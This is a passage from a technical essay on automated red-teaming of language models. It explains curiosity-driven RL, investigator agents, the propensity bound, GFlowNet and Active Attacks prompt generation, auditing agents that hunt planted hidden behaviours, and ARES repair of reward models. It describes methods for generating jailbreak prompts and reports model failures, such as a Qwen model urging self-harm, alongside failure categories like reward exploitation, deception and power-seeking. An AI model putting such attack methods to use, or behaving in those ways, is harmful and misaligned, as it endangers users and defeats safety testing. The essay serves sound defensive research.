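The expected reward is highest when the writer always produces the single best prompt, so the reward gives it no reason to keep a second prompt that works slightly less well. The KL penalty spreads the probability out, but only as far as its weight allows. By the same derivation as for RLHF, the best possible writer is

$$\pi^*(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

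where $R(x)$ is the average score of the responses to prompt $x$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the writer before training. Hong and colleagues, who set out to fix the problem, used a $\beta$ of 0.001. Take two prompts that were equally likely before training and whose responses score 0.95 and 0.90 on average. At the optimum, the first is about $5\times10^{21}$ times as likely as the second, so the second would never appear.

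Training can narrow the search long before the prompt-writing model nears the optimum. The model learns only from prompts it has already tried, so early successes become more common and crowd out prompts that might have worked just as well. A heavier penalty slows this narrowing, but it also keeps the model close to an ordinary language model, which seldom writes prompts that draw harmful responses.

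Ten thousand questions about invisibility reveal roughly one weakness. A developer who fixed it and saw the rate of harmful responses fall sharply could easily conclude that the chatbot was now safe, even though the questions had tested for little else.

### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues' method, curiosity-driven red teaming, adds rewards for prompts that are unlike earlier ones. For targets that follow instructions, the quantity to maximise is the average of

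$$R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x\mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid z)}-\lambda_E\log\pi(x\mid z)+\lambda_1B_{\text{words}}(x)+\lambda_2B_{\text{meaning}}(x)+G(x)$$

The writer starts from $z$, a list of three ordinary instructions picked at random from a public dataset, and adds a fourth item, which is the test prompt $x$. The target responds with $y$, and $R(y)$ is the judge's probability that $y$ is toxic. The second term is the KL penalty.

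The third term is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts that the writer itself was unlikely to produce. Its weight, $\lambda_E$, was 0.01, which would be enough to cut the ratio at the optimum in the two-prompt example from $5\times10^{21}$ to about 94. The bonus also weakens the pull towards normal language, so $G(x)$ compensates by subtracting a separate classifier's estimate of the probability that the prompt is gibberish.

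The two novelty rewards are

$$B_{\text{words}}(x)=-\sum_{n=1}^{K}\text{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal X}(x,n)$$

$$B_{\text{meaning}}(x)=-\sum_{x'\in\mathcal X}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)$$

Here $\mathcal X$ is the set of all prompts written so far in training. SelfBLEU measures how many of the $n$-word sequences in a prompt also occur in earlier prompts, so the first reward discourages reused phrases. The function $\phi$ turns a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the second reward uses these lists to discourage saying the same thing in other words. Both rewards had a weight of 1.

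Both rewards depend on the record of earlier prompts, so a prompt's total reward falls each time the writer repeats it. Suppose a prompt scores 0.9 for toxicity and loses 0.1 for similarity, for a total of 0.8. After hundreds of near-copies, the similarity penalty might be 0.8, which leaves a total of 0.1. An untried prompt that scores only 0.5 for toxicity and loses 0.1 for similarity is then the better choice, with a total of 0.4. The entropy bonus doesn't depend on earlier prompts, so a writer can be quite random and still produce prompts similar to those it has already tried.

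The researchers compared their method with plain reinforcement learning as Perez and colleagues had used it, and with a variant that rewards variety in the target's responses. They also tested two baselines without training, in which they instructed a model to write provocative prompts, with or without examples. Every model trained to write prompts was the smallest GPT-2, which has 137 million parameters.

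Against a GPT-2 model that continued film reviews, the curiosity method's prompts drew toxic text about as often as those from the other trained prompt generators, and were much more varied. Against GPT-2 and Dolly-7B models that followed instructions, its prompts also drew toxic responses more often. The gap was largest for Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023. Each method generated 120,000 prompts. About 50,000 different prompts from the curiosity method drew responses that scored above 0.9 for toxicity, compared with around 500 for the baselines. The variant that rewards varied responses had a higher share of toxic responses, but mostly because it kept sending identical prompts.

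The results of plain reinforcement learning also varied widely with the random seed. Four runs against GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct that differed only in their seed found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 different prompts above the same threshold.

Hong and colleagues then varied parts of the method on the film-review task. A heavier KL penalty made the prompts more varied, but they worked less often. Raising the writer's sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 helped, but much less than the novelty rewards did. The entropy bonus alone made the prompts slightly more varied in meaning and no more varied in wording. The reward for new wording improved both. All three terms together gave the most variety without reducing toxic responses.

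Two prompts can count as varied by these measures, sharing no phrases and differing somewhat in meaning, and still ask about the same subject. The paper prints nine prompts that plain reinforcement learning produced against Dolly, and eight of them ask for the difference between two kinds of people. The nine from the curiosity method are much less repetitive, but five are about sex acts or prostitution.

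### The 196 prompts for Llama 2

Llama 2 7B chat had scored zero on Meta's ToxiGen test, but the small GPT-2 model that wrote the prompts found 196 that drew responses scored as toxic by the same ToxiGen classifier Meta had used. In the same setup against Dolly, each method wrote 40,000 prompts. If the GPT-2 model also wrote 40,000 for Llama 2, about 0.5% of them succeeded.

The paper prints 14 different examples. The table describes nine of them.

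| Subject of the prompt | Claim in the response | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the user's cat is a good friend | Cats are not sentient and can't be friends with people | 99% |
| A garbled passage about dating a group of children | This is impossible because children can't consent | 97% |
| A garbled request about "Spain's best men" | Spain is a country, not a person | 95% |
| Being a doctor | The user is a language model and can't become one | 94% |
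| Whether a dog has a cat or dog in the house | Dogs and cats can't live in the same house | 91% |
| The greatest achievement of a Chinese cook | A Chinese cook has no personal life or experiences | 88% |
| What a child can do for a parent | Children can't give any form of support | 85% |
| The number of dogs in a litter | Dogs can't have offspring, so the answer is zero | 67% |
| Playing college football | College football is not a real or safe sport | 51% |

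None of the 14 responses contains a slur, an insult, a threat or sexual material. The refusal to discuss dating children is what a safe model should say, and the correction about Spain is sensible. Most of the others are false or muddled. Three are demeaning if taken literally, and a strict reader might count them as mildly harmful. One is about the Chinese cook, and the other two deny that children can help or make decisions.

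The odd denials were probably caused in part by Llama 2's instructions in this test. Under those instructions, if a question "is not factually coherent", the model should explain why instead of answering. Several responses repeat that phrase almost word for word about ordinary questions. Running the same prompts without the instruction would show how much it contributed.

The classifier reacted so strongly because the responses resemble the text it learned to detect. Subtle hate speech often describes members of a group as incapable of something, and a sentence such as "children are not capable of providing any form of support" has the same form. The classifier may have applied the same pattern to responses about cats and football.

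Reinforcement learning makes such errors more likely to appear. The same classifier supplied the reward during the search and made the final count of failures, and a false alarm earns the same reward as a real failure. A classifier that almost never errs on ordinary responses can therefore have a high error rate on the responses a search finds.

Hong and colleagues checked a judge against GPT-4, but the judge was a different hate-speech classifier and the responses came from Dolly. They report that GPT-4 agreed with 71% of the judge's toxic verdicts. Their breakdown of the same verdicts, read as labelled, gives 53%, because the judge and GPT-4 both called 23.6% of the responses toxic and the judge alone flagged another 20.9%. The labels in the breakdown may be swapped. Neither figure applies to Llama 2, because truly toxic responses are much rarer in its output.

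The paper reports no human review of the 196 responses, so the number that are actually harmful is unknown. The printed examples suggest that it is small. The researchers chose these examples but had no obvious reason to hold back worse ones, since the same appendix prints crude sexual and racist responses from Dolly. They give no results for the other search methods on Llama 2, so this test doesn't show that the novelty rewards were necessary.

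In a small comparison described in an appendix to the paper, sixteen of the researchers and their colleagues each spent five minutes trying to make Llama 2 produce toxic text. None of their 100 prompts drew a response that scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign of the strength of automated search, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. Even if the participants' success rate had been 0.5%, the rate estimated above for the search, they would have had a 61% chance of failing on all 100 attempts.

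The search found a fault it was not looking for. Llama 2 7B chat told people that their reasonable questions made no sense, and gave false reasons. One such question was how many dogs can be in a litter, which few human testers would have asked while trying to provoke hate speech.

### Investigator agents

A toxicity classifier limits the search to one kind of harm. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write prompts. This model, called an investigator, takes the target behaviour as an input, either as an exact response or as a written description with a question for the judge. They trained the investigator once on many behaviours, so the tester doesn't need to run a new search for each one.

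Finding a prompt that produces a given response is hard, but generating a response to a prompt takes only one run of the model. The researchers therefore ran the target, Llama 3.1 8B, on a large set of prompts and saved its responses. They then trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its response.

These guesses were usually on the right subject but didn't reliably produce the response. In the second stage, the investigator wrote several prompts for each response, and the researchers compared them by $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, the target's log-probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$. DPO, which developers also use to make chatbots safer, then trained the investigator to favour the higher-scoring prompts.

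This stage often collapsed in the same way as the earlier searches. Many investigators learned to ask the target to repeat the desired response, which works for almost anything and reveals little. The researchers' remedy was to train in rounds. From the second round on, the score of a prompt is

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)-\lambda\log\bar p(x\mid y)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. A prompt that those investigators would readily write has a high $\bar p$ and loses much of its score, so the new investigator has to find another approach. The final system combines all the rounds.

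On ordinary web text, entropy, a measure of variety, was 0.40 after the first round of DPO and 1.43 for the combined system. The combined system's best prompts also worked slightly better, although its average prompt worked less well. Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards penalise similarity to individual past prompts, whereas this method penalises whatever earlier investigators were likely to write. Another approach, GFlowNet training, aims to produce a model that writes each prompt with probability proportional to its reward.

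The main safety test used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. The researchers counted a request as a success if any of 25 prompts from the investigator drew a harmful response. A GPT-4 grader judged the responses, and the researchers say it gives some false positives. They also tried the prompts on models that the investigator had not trained against.

| Target | Investigator first trained on real conversations | Investigator first trained on synthetic conversations |
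|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |

The real conversations came from WildChat, which may include attacks written by people. The second column uses UltraChat, which language models wrote. Without human examples, the investigator still succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B but no longer succeeded against Claude, so some of the attacks it seemed to discover may have come from people through the training data. The difference for GPT-4o is only four requests out of 50. All of the target models are at least two years old.

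The same method could also search for faults unrelated to refusals. The researchers looked for prompts that made Llama 3.1 8B endorse 3,600 common misconceptions, without copying the misconception into the prompt. They succeeded for 85% of the misconceptions, and for 93% when they pooled 75 prompts from three rounds. They also took 3,804 descriptions of disordered behaviour from a psychiatric manual and drew responses that matched 81% of them.

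Llama 3.1 8B judged its own responses in both tests, and some of the successes are doubtful. One prompt is a first-person account of turning into a vampire after a bite. The model continued the account, and its response was counted as expressing the false belief that vampire bites turn people into vampires, though a person would more likely read it as fiction.

### The propensity bound

All of these searches need some early successes to learn from. If a behaviour appears once in a million responses, nearly every prompt gets a reward of zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish a bad prompt from one that is almost good enough. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes a solution called the propensity bound (PRBO) from Transluce, the non-profit research lab where she works.

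*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, like Angell and colleagues' importance sampling, draws responses from a helper model that is more prone to failure than the target. The method adjusts the reward for the difference between the two models.

A simplified version with a yes-or-no judge shows why this gives a bound. Let $p(x)$ be the target's failure probability on prompt $x$, and suppose the helper $q$ gives only harmful responses. Then

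$$p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The right-hand side adds up the target's probabilities for all the harmful responses that the helper can give. There may be others, so the true value can only be larger. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, which gives

$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]$$

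Suppose one prompt has a failure probability of one in a billion and another has a probability of one in a hundred million. A thousand ordinary samples of each would almost certainly contain no failures, so both prompts would look equally useless. If there is a single harmful response and the helper always gives it, the bound is exact and is 2.3 higher for the second prompt. Training can use that difference to move towards better prompts while real failures are still far too rare to observe.

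Taking logarithms also reduces the effect of the enormous weights that can make an ordinary importance-sampling estimate unreliable. However, the bound can be well below the true failure probability. For example, if the target gives one harmful response once in 10,000 samples and another once in a million, and the helper gives each half the time, the bound is about one in 50,000. The true probability is about five times as high. This gap matters little for a search, as long as better prompts tend to get higher bounds.

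Transluce's version also handles graded scores. According to *3b1b Talent*, a page where the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown presents the lab's work, this version bounds both how often and how closely a model's responses fit a written description. Transluce used it to train investigators against open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and found that models sometimes encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In Schwettmann's example, a Qwen model advised a simulated user with anxiety and depression to injure themselves.

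Judge error could not explain a response like that, as it could the cats and football results in the Llama 2 test. A tester focused on malicious requests would also be likely to miss this failure, because the user wants help. But the method requires the probabilities that the target assigns to particular responses, so outsiders can't apply it to most closed chatbots.

The bound rarely led to any success when Burzyński and colleagues trained investigators on one prohibited behaviour at a time, but it gave the highest success rates of the three methods they compared when they trained on several behaviours together. A likely reason is that the easier behaviours give the investigator early successes to learn from.

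### Agents that choose their own tests

Newer investigator agents work more like human auditors. They hold conversations, run batches of tests, and use the results to decide what to try next. Developers can measure how much such an agent misses by planting a known fault in a model and asking the agent to find it. They can't measure this on an ordinary model, because nobody knows how many failures it has.

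*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent found the planted fault in one such exercise only 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The agent tended to get stuck on its early hypotheses, much as reinforcement learning gets stuck on early successes. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026) uses a similar agent on a larger collection of models with hidden behaviours, and runs it 16 times for each combination of model and tool set to get reliable estimates. Some of its tools read or alter the target's internal activity. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the 42% doesn't transfer directly to an ordinary chatbot. But it suggests that an audit with no findings is weak evidence of safety, especially if the agent ran only once.

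### Human and automated search compared

Automated prompts are far cheaper than human-written ones. If Hong and colleagues' Llama 2 run produced 40,000 prompts, a model small enough to run on a laptop wrote about as many attacks as all of Anthropic's crowdworkers, although each of the crowdworkers' attacks was a whole conversation. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang (2025) lists cost, speed, and sparing people the distress of reading harmful material among the arguments for automation, but argues that it should support human testers because relying on it too heavily can erode testers' judgement and independence.

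Cost per prompt is a poor guide to cost per useful finding. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do, so comparing success rates per attempt isn't fair. Human skill also varies widely, and most attempts in an open competition may come from beginners, in which case an average over all participants would understate what a skilled person can do.

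*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attempts on the same set of challenges. Automated attempts had a higher success rate on most of them, particularly those that rewarded systematic exploration or pattern matching. Manual attempts sometimes did better on challenges that needed creative reasoning. The figures come from users' own sessions, so automated attempts may have succeeded more often because more skilled users chose to automate. Each challenge also had a definite goal, so the results don't show how well either approach finds harms that nobody has described in advance.

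Perez and colleagues' comparison with BAD is more direct evidence about variety. They listed the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that were most likely to signal offence, and 37 of them did not occur in BAD. Of the 100 most telling phrases in the machine-written questions, 35 were missing from what people had written. The machine-written set has 500,000 questions and BAD has 2,598 opening questions, so some of the phrases may be missing from BAD simply because it is smaller.

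Of the human questions, 36% were offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from the untrained writer. Machine-written questions therefore more often show how a chatbot responds to polite users. This makes the untrained writer's questions more realistic in one respect, but a trained writer can produce prompts very unlike anything a user would send. Several of the prompts that worked on Llama 2 were barely grammatical, despite the gibberish penalty.

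In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) make the search more realistic by looking for categories of user queries instead of single prompts. A useful category is specific enough to make the model break its guidelines reliably and general enough to occur in real use. A category is also easier to act on than a single prompt, because it shows developers which kind of conversation goes wrong.

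Automated search has the most trouble finding kinds of harm that nobody foresaw, because someone has to define what the search is rewarded for finding. Perez and colleagues found that their chatbot gave out real people's phone numbers and repeated passages from its training data, but only after they had written software to detect both. The search could still produce surprising results within a kind of harm they had already defined. When they had a language model suggest groups of people to ask about, they found that the chatbot was most offensive about majority groups such as white men, perhaps because its prompt favoured minorities.

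A person can notice a problem that nobody has listed, as Anthropic's staff did with "4chan mode". But people also miss things, and none of Anthropic's crowdworkers thought to ask for a harmful program. Instructions shape what human and automated testers look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions for human and automated teams and sorts automated systems partly by how their designers prime them to find harms. The available evidence favours using people to notice new kinds of harm and machines to find many instances of each kind.

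### From a found failure to a failure rate

Automated search looks for prompts with a high failure probability but doesn't measure how often they appear in real traffic, which matters just as much for a model's overall failure rate. The propensity bound has the same limitation because it only estimates the probability of failure on a given prompt.

Ranking prompts by how likely they are to draw a harmful response can give a developer different priorities from ranking them by how many harmful responses they cause. Suppose a service receives a billion messages a day. One prompt draws a harmful response 90% of the time, but people send it only once in 10 billion messages. Another kind of prompt draws one only once in a thousand times, but makes up 1% of traffic. The first causes about one harmful response every 11 days and the second about 10,000 a day, yet a search that rewards a high failure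 probability would rank the first far higher. The first may still matter more if the harm is severe enough, or if people start sharing the prompt.

The number of prompts a search finds isn't a rate either. With no change in the model, a longer run against Llama 2 would probably have found more than 196, and a stricter judge would have counted fewer. Even the 3.7% in Perez and colleagues' first experiment applies only to the questions their language model wrote.

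Schwettmann says that Transluce's techniques find situations that might bring out a behaviour but don't show how likely those situations are in the real world. Developers with access to user data can measure the behaviour in that data. For everyone else, Transluce is building simulated users that are meant to be realistic enough to compare models. The comparison will be only as good as the simulation, and checking the simulation still requires data on what real users send.

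## Retraining on the failures that were found

Developers can turn the prompts from an automated search into training data by pairing each one with a refusal or another safe response. The retrained model will usually refuse those prompts. To learn whether it also refuses prompts that the search missed, a tester has to attack it with prompts from a different source.

Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether safety training carries over to cases it didn't cover. Training in 44 languages also improved safety in 16 others, but Llama 2, trained to recover from harmful openings, recovered less well when the harm began in the middle of a refusal.

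### Sampling prompts in proportion to their success

A search that keeps finding the same weakness provides little to train on. To get more variety, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained the prompt writer as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), so that each prompt's probability would be proportional to its reward. They defined the reward of a prompt $x$ as

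$$R(x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\left(\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log c(x,y)\big]\right)$$

Here $c(x,y)$ is the judge's probability that response $y$ is harmful, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the prompt's probability under the original prompt writer, which favours natural wording. Training minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{Z\,\pi(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2$$

where $\pi$ is the writer in training and $Z$ is a constant that it learns along the way. The loss is zero for every prompt only if $\pi(x)=R(x)/Z$, which is the desired proportionality.

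The optimal writer under a KL penalty has much the same form, so the target distribution is not the main novelty. But $\beta$ was 0.1 here, compared with 0.001 in Hong and colleagues' experiments. If one prompt always draws responses that score 0.95, and an equally natural prompt always draws responses that score 0.90, the first should be only 1.7 times as likely as the second. The loss also applies to any prompt, including one the writer no longer produces, so training can keep returning to old successes, whereas PPO learns only from fresh samples.

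This worked on models with little safety training, but only 11.6% of the prompts succeeded against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google chat model. One difficulty is that a prompt's naturalness can outweigh everything else. Lee and colleagues list two prompts that were almost equally effective, but the difference in their naturalness scores would make one about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the other.

They therefore added a second stage. They collected all the prompts from the first stage that passed minimum scores for harmfulness and naturalness, then retrained the original writer to imitate them, weighting each prompt equally. This raised the success rate to 85.2%.

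### Attacking the retrained model with other prompts

Lee and colleagues tested the prompts as training data, using 1,024 from each of six search methods. They told Gemma to refuse each prompt, then used supervised fine-tuning to make it give the same refusal without being told. The table shows how often the retrained copies gave harmful responses to three kinds of new prompt.

| Source of the training prompts | Few-shot prompts | GFlowNet, first stage | GFlowNet, both stages |
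|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of known toxic prompts | 18.5% | 11.9% | 92.3% |
| Few-shot prompting | 15.2% | 10.8% | 82.5% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 17.2% | 11.1% | 81.1% |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 17.7% | 11.1% | 88.1% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 1.7% | 0.7% | 3.8% |

In few-shot prompting, a model is given a few toxic prompts and writes another. Training on such prompts barely protected Gemma even against new ones of the same kind, probably because Gemma had already refused most of them. Plain reinforcement learning produced prompts that worked 98% of the time but were nearly identical, so Gemma learned to refuse little else. Only the two-stage prompts were both effective and varied, and training on them protected Gemma against prompts from other methods.

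The evidence for that protection is limited. The paper also tested prompts from plain reinforcement learning and from a search with novelty rewards, but these failed completely against every retrained copy, so they can't show which training data worked best. The GFlowNet prompt generators in both stages also started from the same GPT-2 model, already fine-tuned on about 3,000 known toxic prompts, so their attacks may have been very similar.

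A later search got past this defence. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) retrained the target during the search as well as after it. Once the target refused the prompts found so far, those prompts no longer earned a reward, so a fresh copy of the prompt writer had to find different ones. After several rounds, the researchers combined the prompts from every round for a final retraining. The extra rounds added about 6% to the running time, and the variety of prompts stopped increasing after the fifth round.

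Prompts from this search still drew harmful responses 31% of the time from models retrained on ordinary GFlowNet finds, while GFlowNet prompts drew them only 0.07% of the time from models retrained on this search's finds. The GFlowNet finds had evidently left out whole subjects. Yun and colleagues print three GFlowNet prompts that all ask, in different words, how to find where someone lives. To catch such repetition, they also counted how many categories of harm the prompts covered.

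Retraining on prompts found by attacking a small model also protected larger models. Yun and colleagues used Active Attacks to find 1,024 prompts against a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, then retrained nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on those prompts. Averaged over attacks from all the search methods, the retrained models responded harmfully 0.7% to 2.5% of the time. When the training prompts came from GFlowNet instead, the range was 0.3% to 44%. The average included new attacks from Active Attacks, which gave an advantage to the models retrained on prompts from that method.

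The gains can transfer much less evenly to other styles of prompt. *AutoRed* (2025) reports that training on 2,000 machine-written prompts made Llama 3 8B much safer on prompts in a similar style. On two sets of prompts in other styles, attack success fell by 25.2% on one and hardly changed on the other. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5.6 against a specially trained attacker, but even at this production scale, they describe robustness as "far from solved" in *GPT-Red*.

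### When the reward model shares the failure

Adding a failure's prompt to RLHF is not enough if the reward model gives the harmful response a high score. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search that tests the reward model and the language model together. A separate model, with its refusals disabled, combines elements such as a topic and a persona into a harmful request, and the search increasingly selects elements that have worked before. The separate model also writes one harmful and one safe response to each request.

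The language model answers the request, and a judge scores the answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (extremely harmful). The reward model scores the two prepared responses, which shows whether it can recognise harm that the language model would not produce. The results fall into three types of failure.

| Type | Language model | Reward model | What needs retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Responds safely | Scores harmful content too highly | Reward model |
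| B | Responds harmfully | Gives the harm a low score | Language model |
| C | Responds harmfully | Gives the harm a high score | Both |

In type B, the reward model is already right, and the language model only needs training on more prompts of that kind. Type A does no immediate damage, but later training could move the language model towards the overrated responses. In type C, ordinary RLHF would make things worse.

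The formula for the RLHF optimum shows why. Suppose the language model responds harmfully to a type C prompt half the time, and the reward model scores those responses $2\beta$ above a refusal. Training on that prompt would raise the share of harmful responses to 88%. If the developer first corrects the reward model so that it scores harmful responses $4\beta$ below a refusal, the same training reduces the share to 1.8%. For this reason, ARES repairs the reward model before the language model.

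Liang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, with a 4-billion-parameter reward model from the company Skywork. They first trained the language model for helpfulness with RLHF. They then ran the search, which collected 4,000 failures and exposed one in 63.5% of its attempts. They used failures of types A and C to make new comparisons for the reward model, then used prompts from types B and C to train the language model by reinforcement learning with the repaired reward model. Both steps also included ordinary helpfulness data and FalseReject, a dataset that teaches models to answer harmless requests that look dangerous. The whole process took 13 hours on eight GPUs.

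For comparison, the researchers ran the same two steps with 10,800 general safety comparisons from an existing dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Test | After helpfulness RLHF | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT: not fully safe | 21% | 6% | 3% |
| HarmBench: not fully safe | 25% | 12% | 5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: not fully safe | 26% | 18% | 4% |
| XSTest: harmless prompts refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |
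| MMLU (general knowledge): correct | 48% | 61% | 56% |
| GSM8K (school maths): correct | 80% | 77% | 82% |

None of the three sets of harmful requests came from the ARES search, so the repair worked on more than the examples found. ARES even did better than the general data on that dataset's own test. Part of that margin may come from the scoring, since the judge gives its best score only to complete refusals. A cautious answer that includes some harmless information could lower a model's score.

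Repeating the search on the repaired system exposed a failure in only 4.3% of attempts. The repeat used the same method as before, so the drop doesn't show how many failures a different search would find. At the original run's speed of about 700 attempts an hour, the search would still find about 30 failures an hour. According to Liang and colleagues, many of the remaining failures involved ambiguous requests where people could disagree about what counts as harm.

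### Which parts of the repair mattered

Several variants of ARES show how much each part contributed.

| Variant | StrongREJECT: not fully safe | HarmBench: not fully safe | XSTest: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 4,000 failures | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Search without learning from successes | 9% | 12% | Not reported |
| Only the language model repaired, 3,000 failures | 6% | 14% | 9% |
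| No general helpfulness data | 4% | Not reported | 14% |
| No FalseReject data | 1% | Not reported | 19% |

The third row differs from the first in using fewer failures as well as in leaving the reward model unrepaired. But the full method had a HarmBench rate of 9% with just 2,000 failures, compared with 14% for repairing the language model alone with 3,000. Repairing the reward model therefore seems to have helped. The argument for repairing the reward model first is convincing, but Liang and colleagues did not compare the two orders.

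The reward model also improved on comparisons from outside the search. On a difficult safety subset of RewardBench, it picked the better response 94.8% of the time after the repair, up from 78.7%. Its accuracy on harmless requests that a model should answer fell from 95.2% to 93.4%, so the repair made it slightly more likely to wrongly prefer a refusal.

### AI agents that design the retraining

ARES applies a fixed recipe to whatever the search finds. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise the recipes. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote training programs, saw the scores and tried again. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes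 on one GPU. The agents could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

The study measures progress as a share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}$$

A rise from 60% to 84%, for example, closes 60% of the gap to 100%. Each kind of failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on them. That mean is zero if the score on any benchmark does not improve.

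| Failure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in a reward | 96% |
| Deception under pressure | 82% |
| Following instructions planted in data | 79% |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Revealing private information | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Making claims a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% |
| Agreeing with users' mistakes | 26% |

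For all ten failures, the top-scoring methods also improved results on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then reran selected methods from the start on larger models to test whether they would still work. The deception method, developed on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, also improved honesty in a Gemma model 4.5 times as large. Because the method generates most of its data from the model it is training, this result shows that the recipe transferred, rather than the training data.

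That method is one way to teach a general rule. It used pairs of examples that were identical except that a statement planted in the prompt was true in one and false in the other. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by contradicting every statement.

Training against one benchmark produced much narrower repairs. Chen and colleagues had three teams of agents work on disguised harmful requests and gave each team a different benchmark to improve. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, depending on the team. But each team's winning method produced an average change close to zero on three benchmarks the team had not trained for. A large gain on the benchmark that guided training can evidently leave most of the underlying failure in place.

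Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method outperformed the human ideas on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. For disguised harmful requests, the agents' best method closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea.

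Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favored the agents. The human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best favors lucky measurements. A fairer test would give the researchers the same feedback and number of attempts. In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, so the human ideas added little.

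### The cost in refused requests

Refusing more often is the easiest way to score well on a safety test. In ARES, leaving out the FalseReject data cut unsafe responses on StrongREJECT from 3% to 1% but raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 10% to 19%. At a service that receives 1,000 requests like those in StrongREJECT and 10,000 like the harmless ones in XSTest, leaving out the data would prevent about 20 unsafe responses and cause about 900 unnecessary refusals.

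Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem when they had agents reduce ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, including self-harm and help with dangerous activities. The best method that passed all the checks closed 21.6% of the combined gap. Another closed 48.0%, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too many acceptable requests. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed this check, as did 84 of the 90 rejected for a 72-billion-parameter model.

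Reducing one of the ten failures rarely made another significantly worse, so the main conflict was between safety in general and willingness to help. Better training data can improve both, however. Liang and colleagues repaired the same language model with prompts from three other search methods, without repairing the reward model. All three sets of prompts left more unsafe responses than the ARES prompts did and caused more refusals of harmless prompts (13% to 19%, compared with 9%).

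Retraining can also weaken other skills. In the main Anthropic experiment, the models became worse at following precise instructions after training for all ten failures, with drops of 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. These methods still passed the capability check because it had too few test questions to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The GFlowNet and Active Attacks studies found little change on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests contain no harmless requests that look dangerous, so they don't measure over-refusal.

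### Shared judges and small models

Both of those studies used the same judge to reward the search and to test the retrained model. If the judge misses some kind of harm, the search is not rewarded for finding it, the training data leave it out and the final test doesn't count it. The measured failure rate could then fall almost to zero while that harm remained as common as before.

False alarms can lead to retraining that mostly teaches a model to refuse what it already refuses. When Lee and colleagues rewarded the search with a hate-speech classifier, it learned to write violent requests that Llama 2 was already refusing. The classifier gave one of these refusals a toxicity score of 0.90, while the safety classifier Llama Guard gave it 0.01. The researchers switched to Llama Guard for models with safety training.

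ARES is less circular, since the repaired reward model guides the final training. But the same judge still identifies the language model's failures during the search and scores the final safety tests. Three security researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with every "safe" label and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. Even if all 100 had been "safe" labels, the check could not rule out a 3% error rate among them, and the repaired model's measured failure rates are only 3% to 5%.

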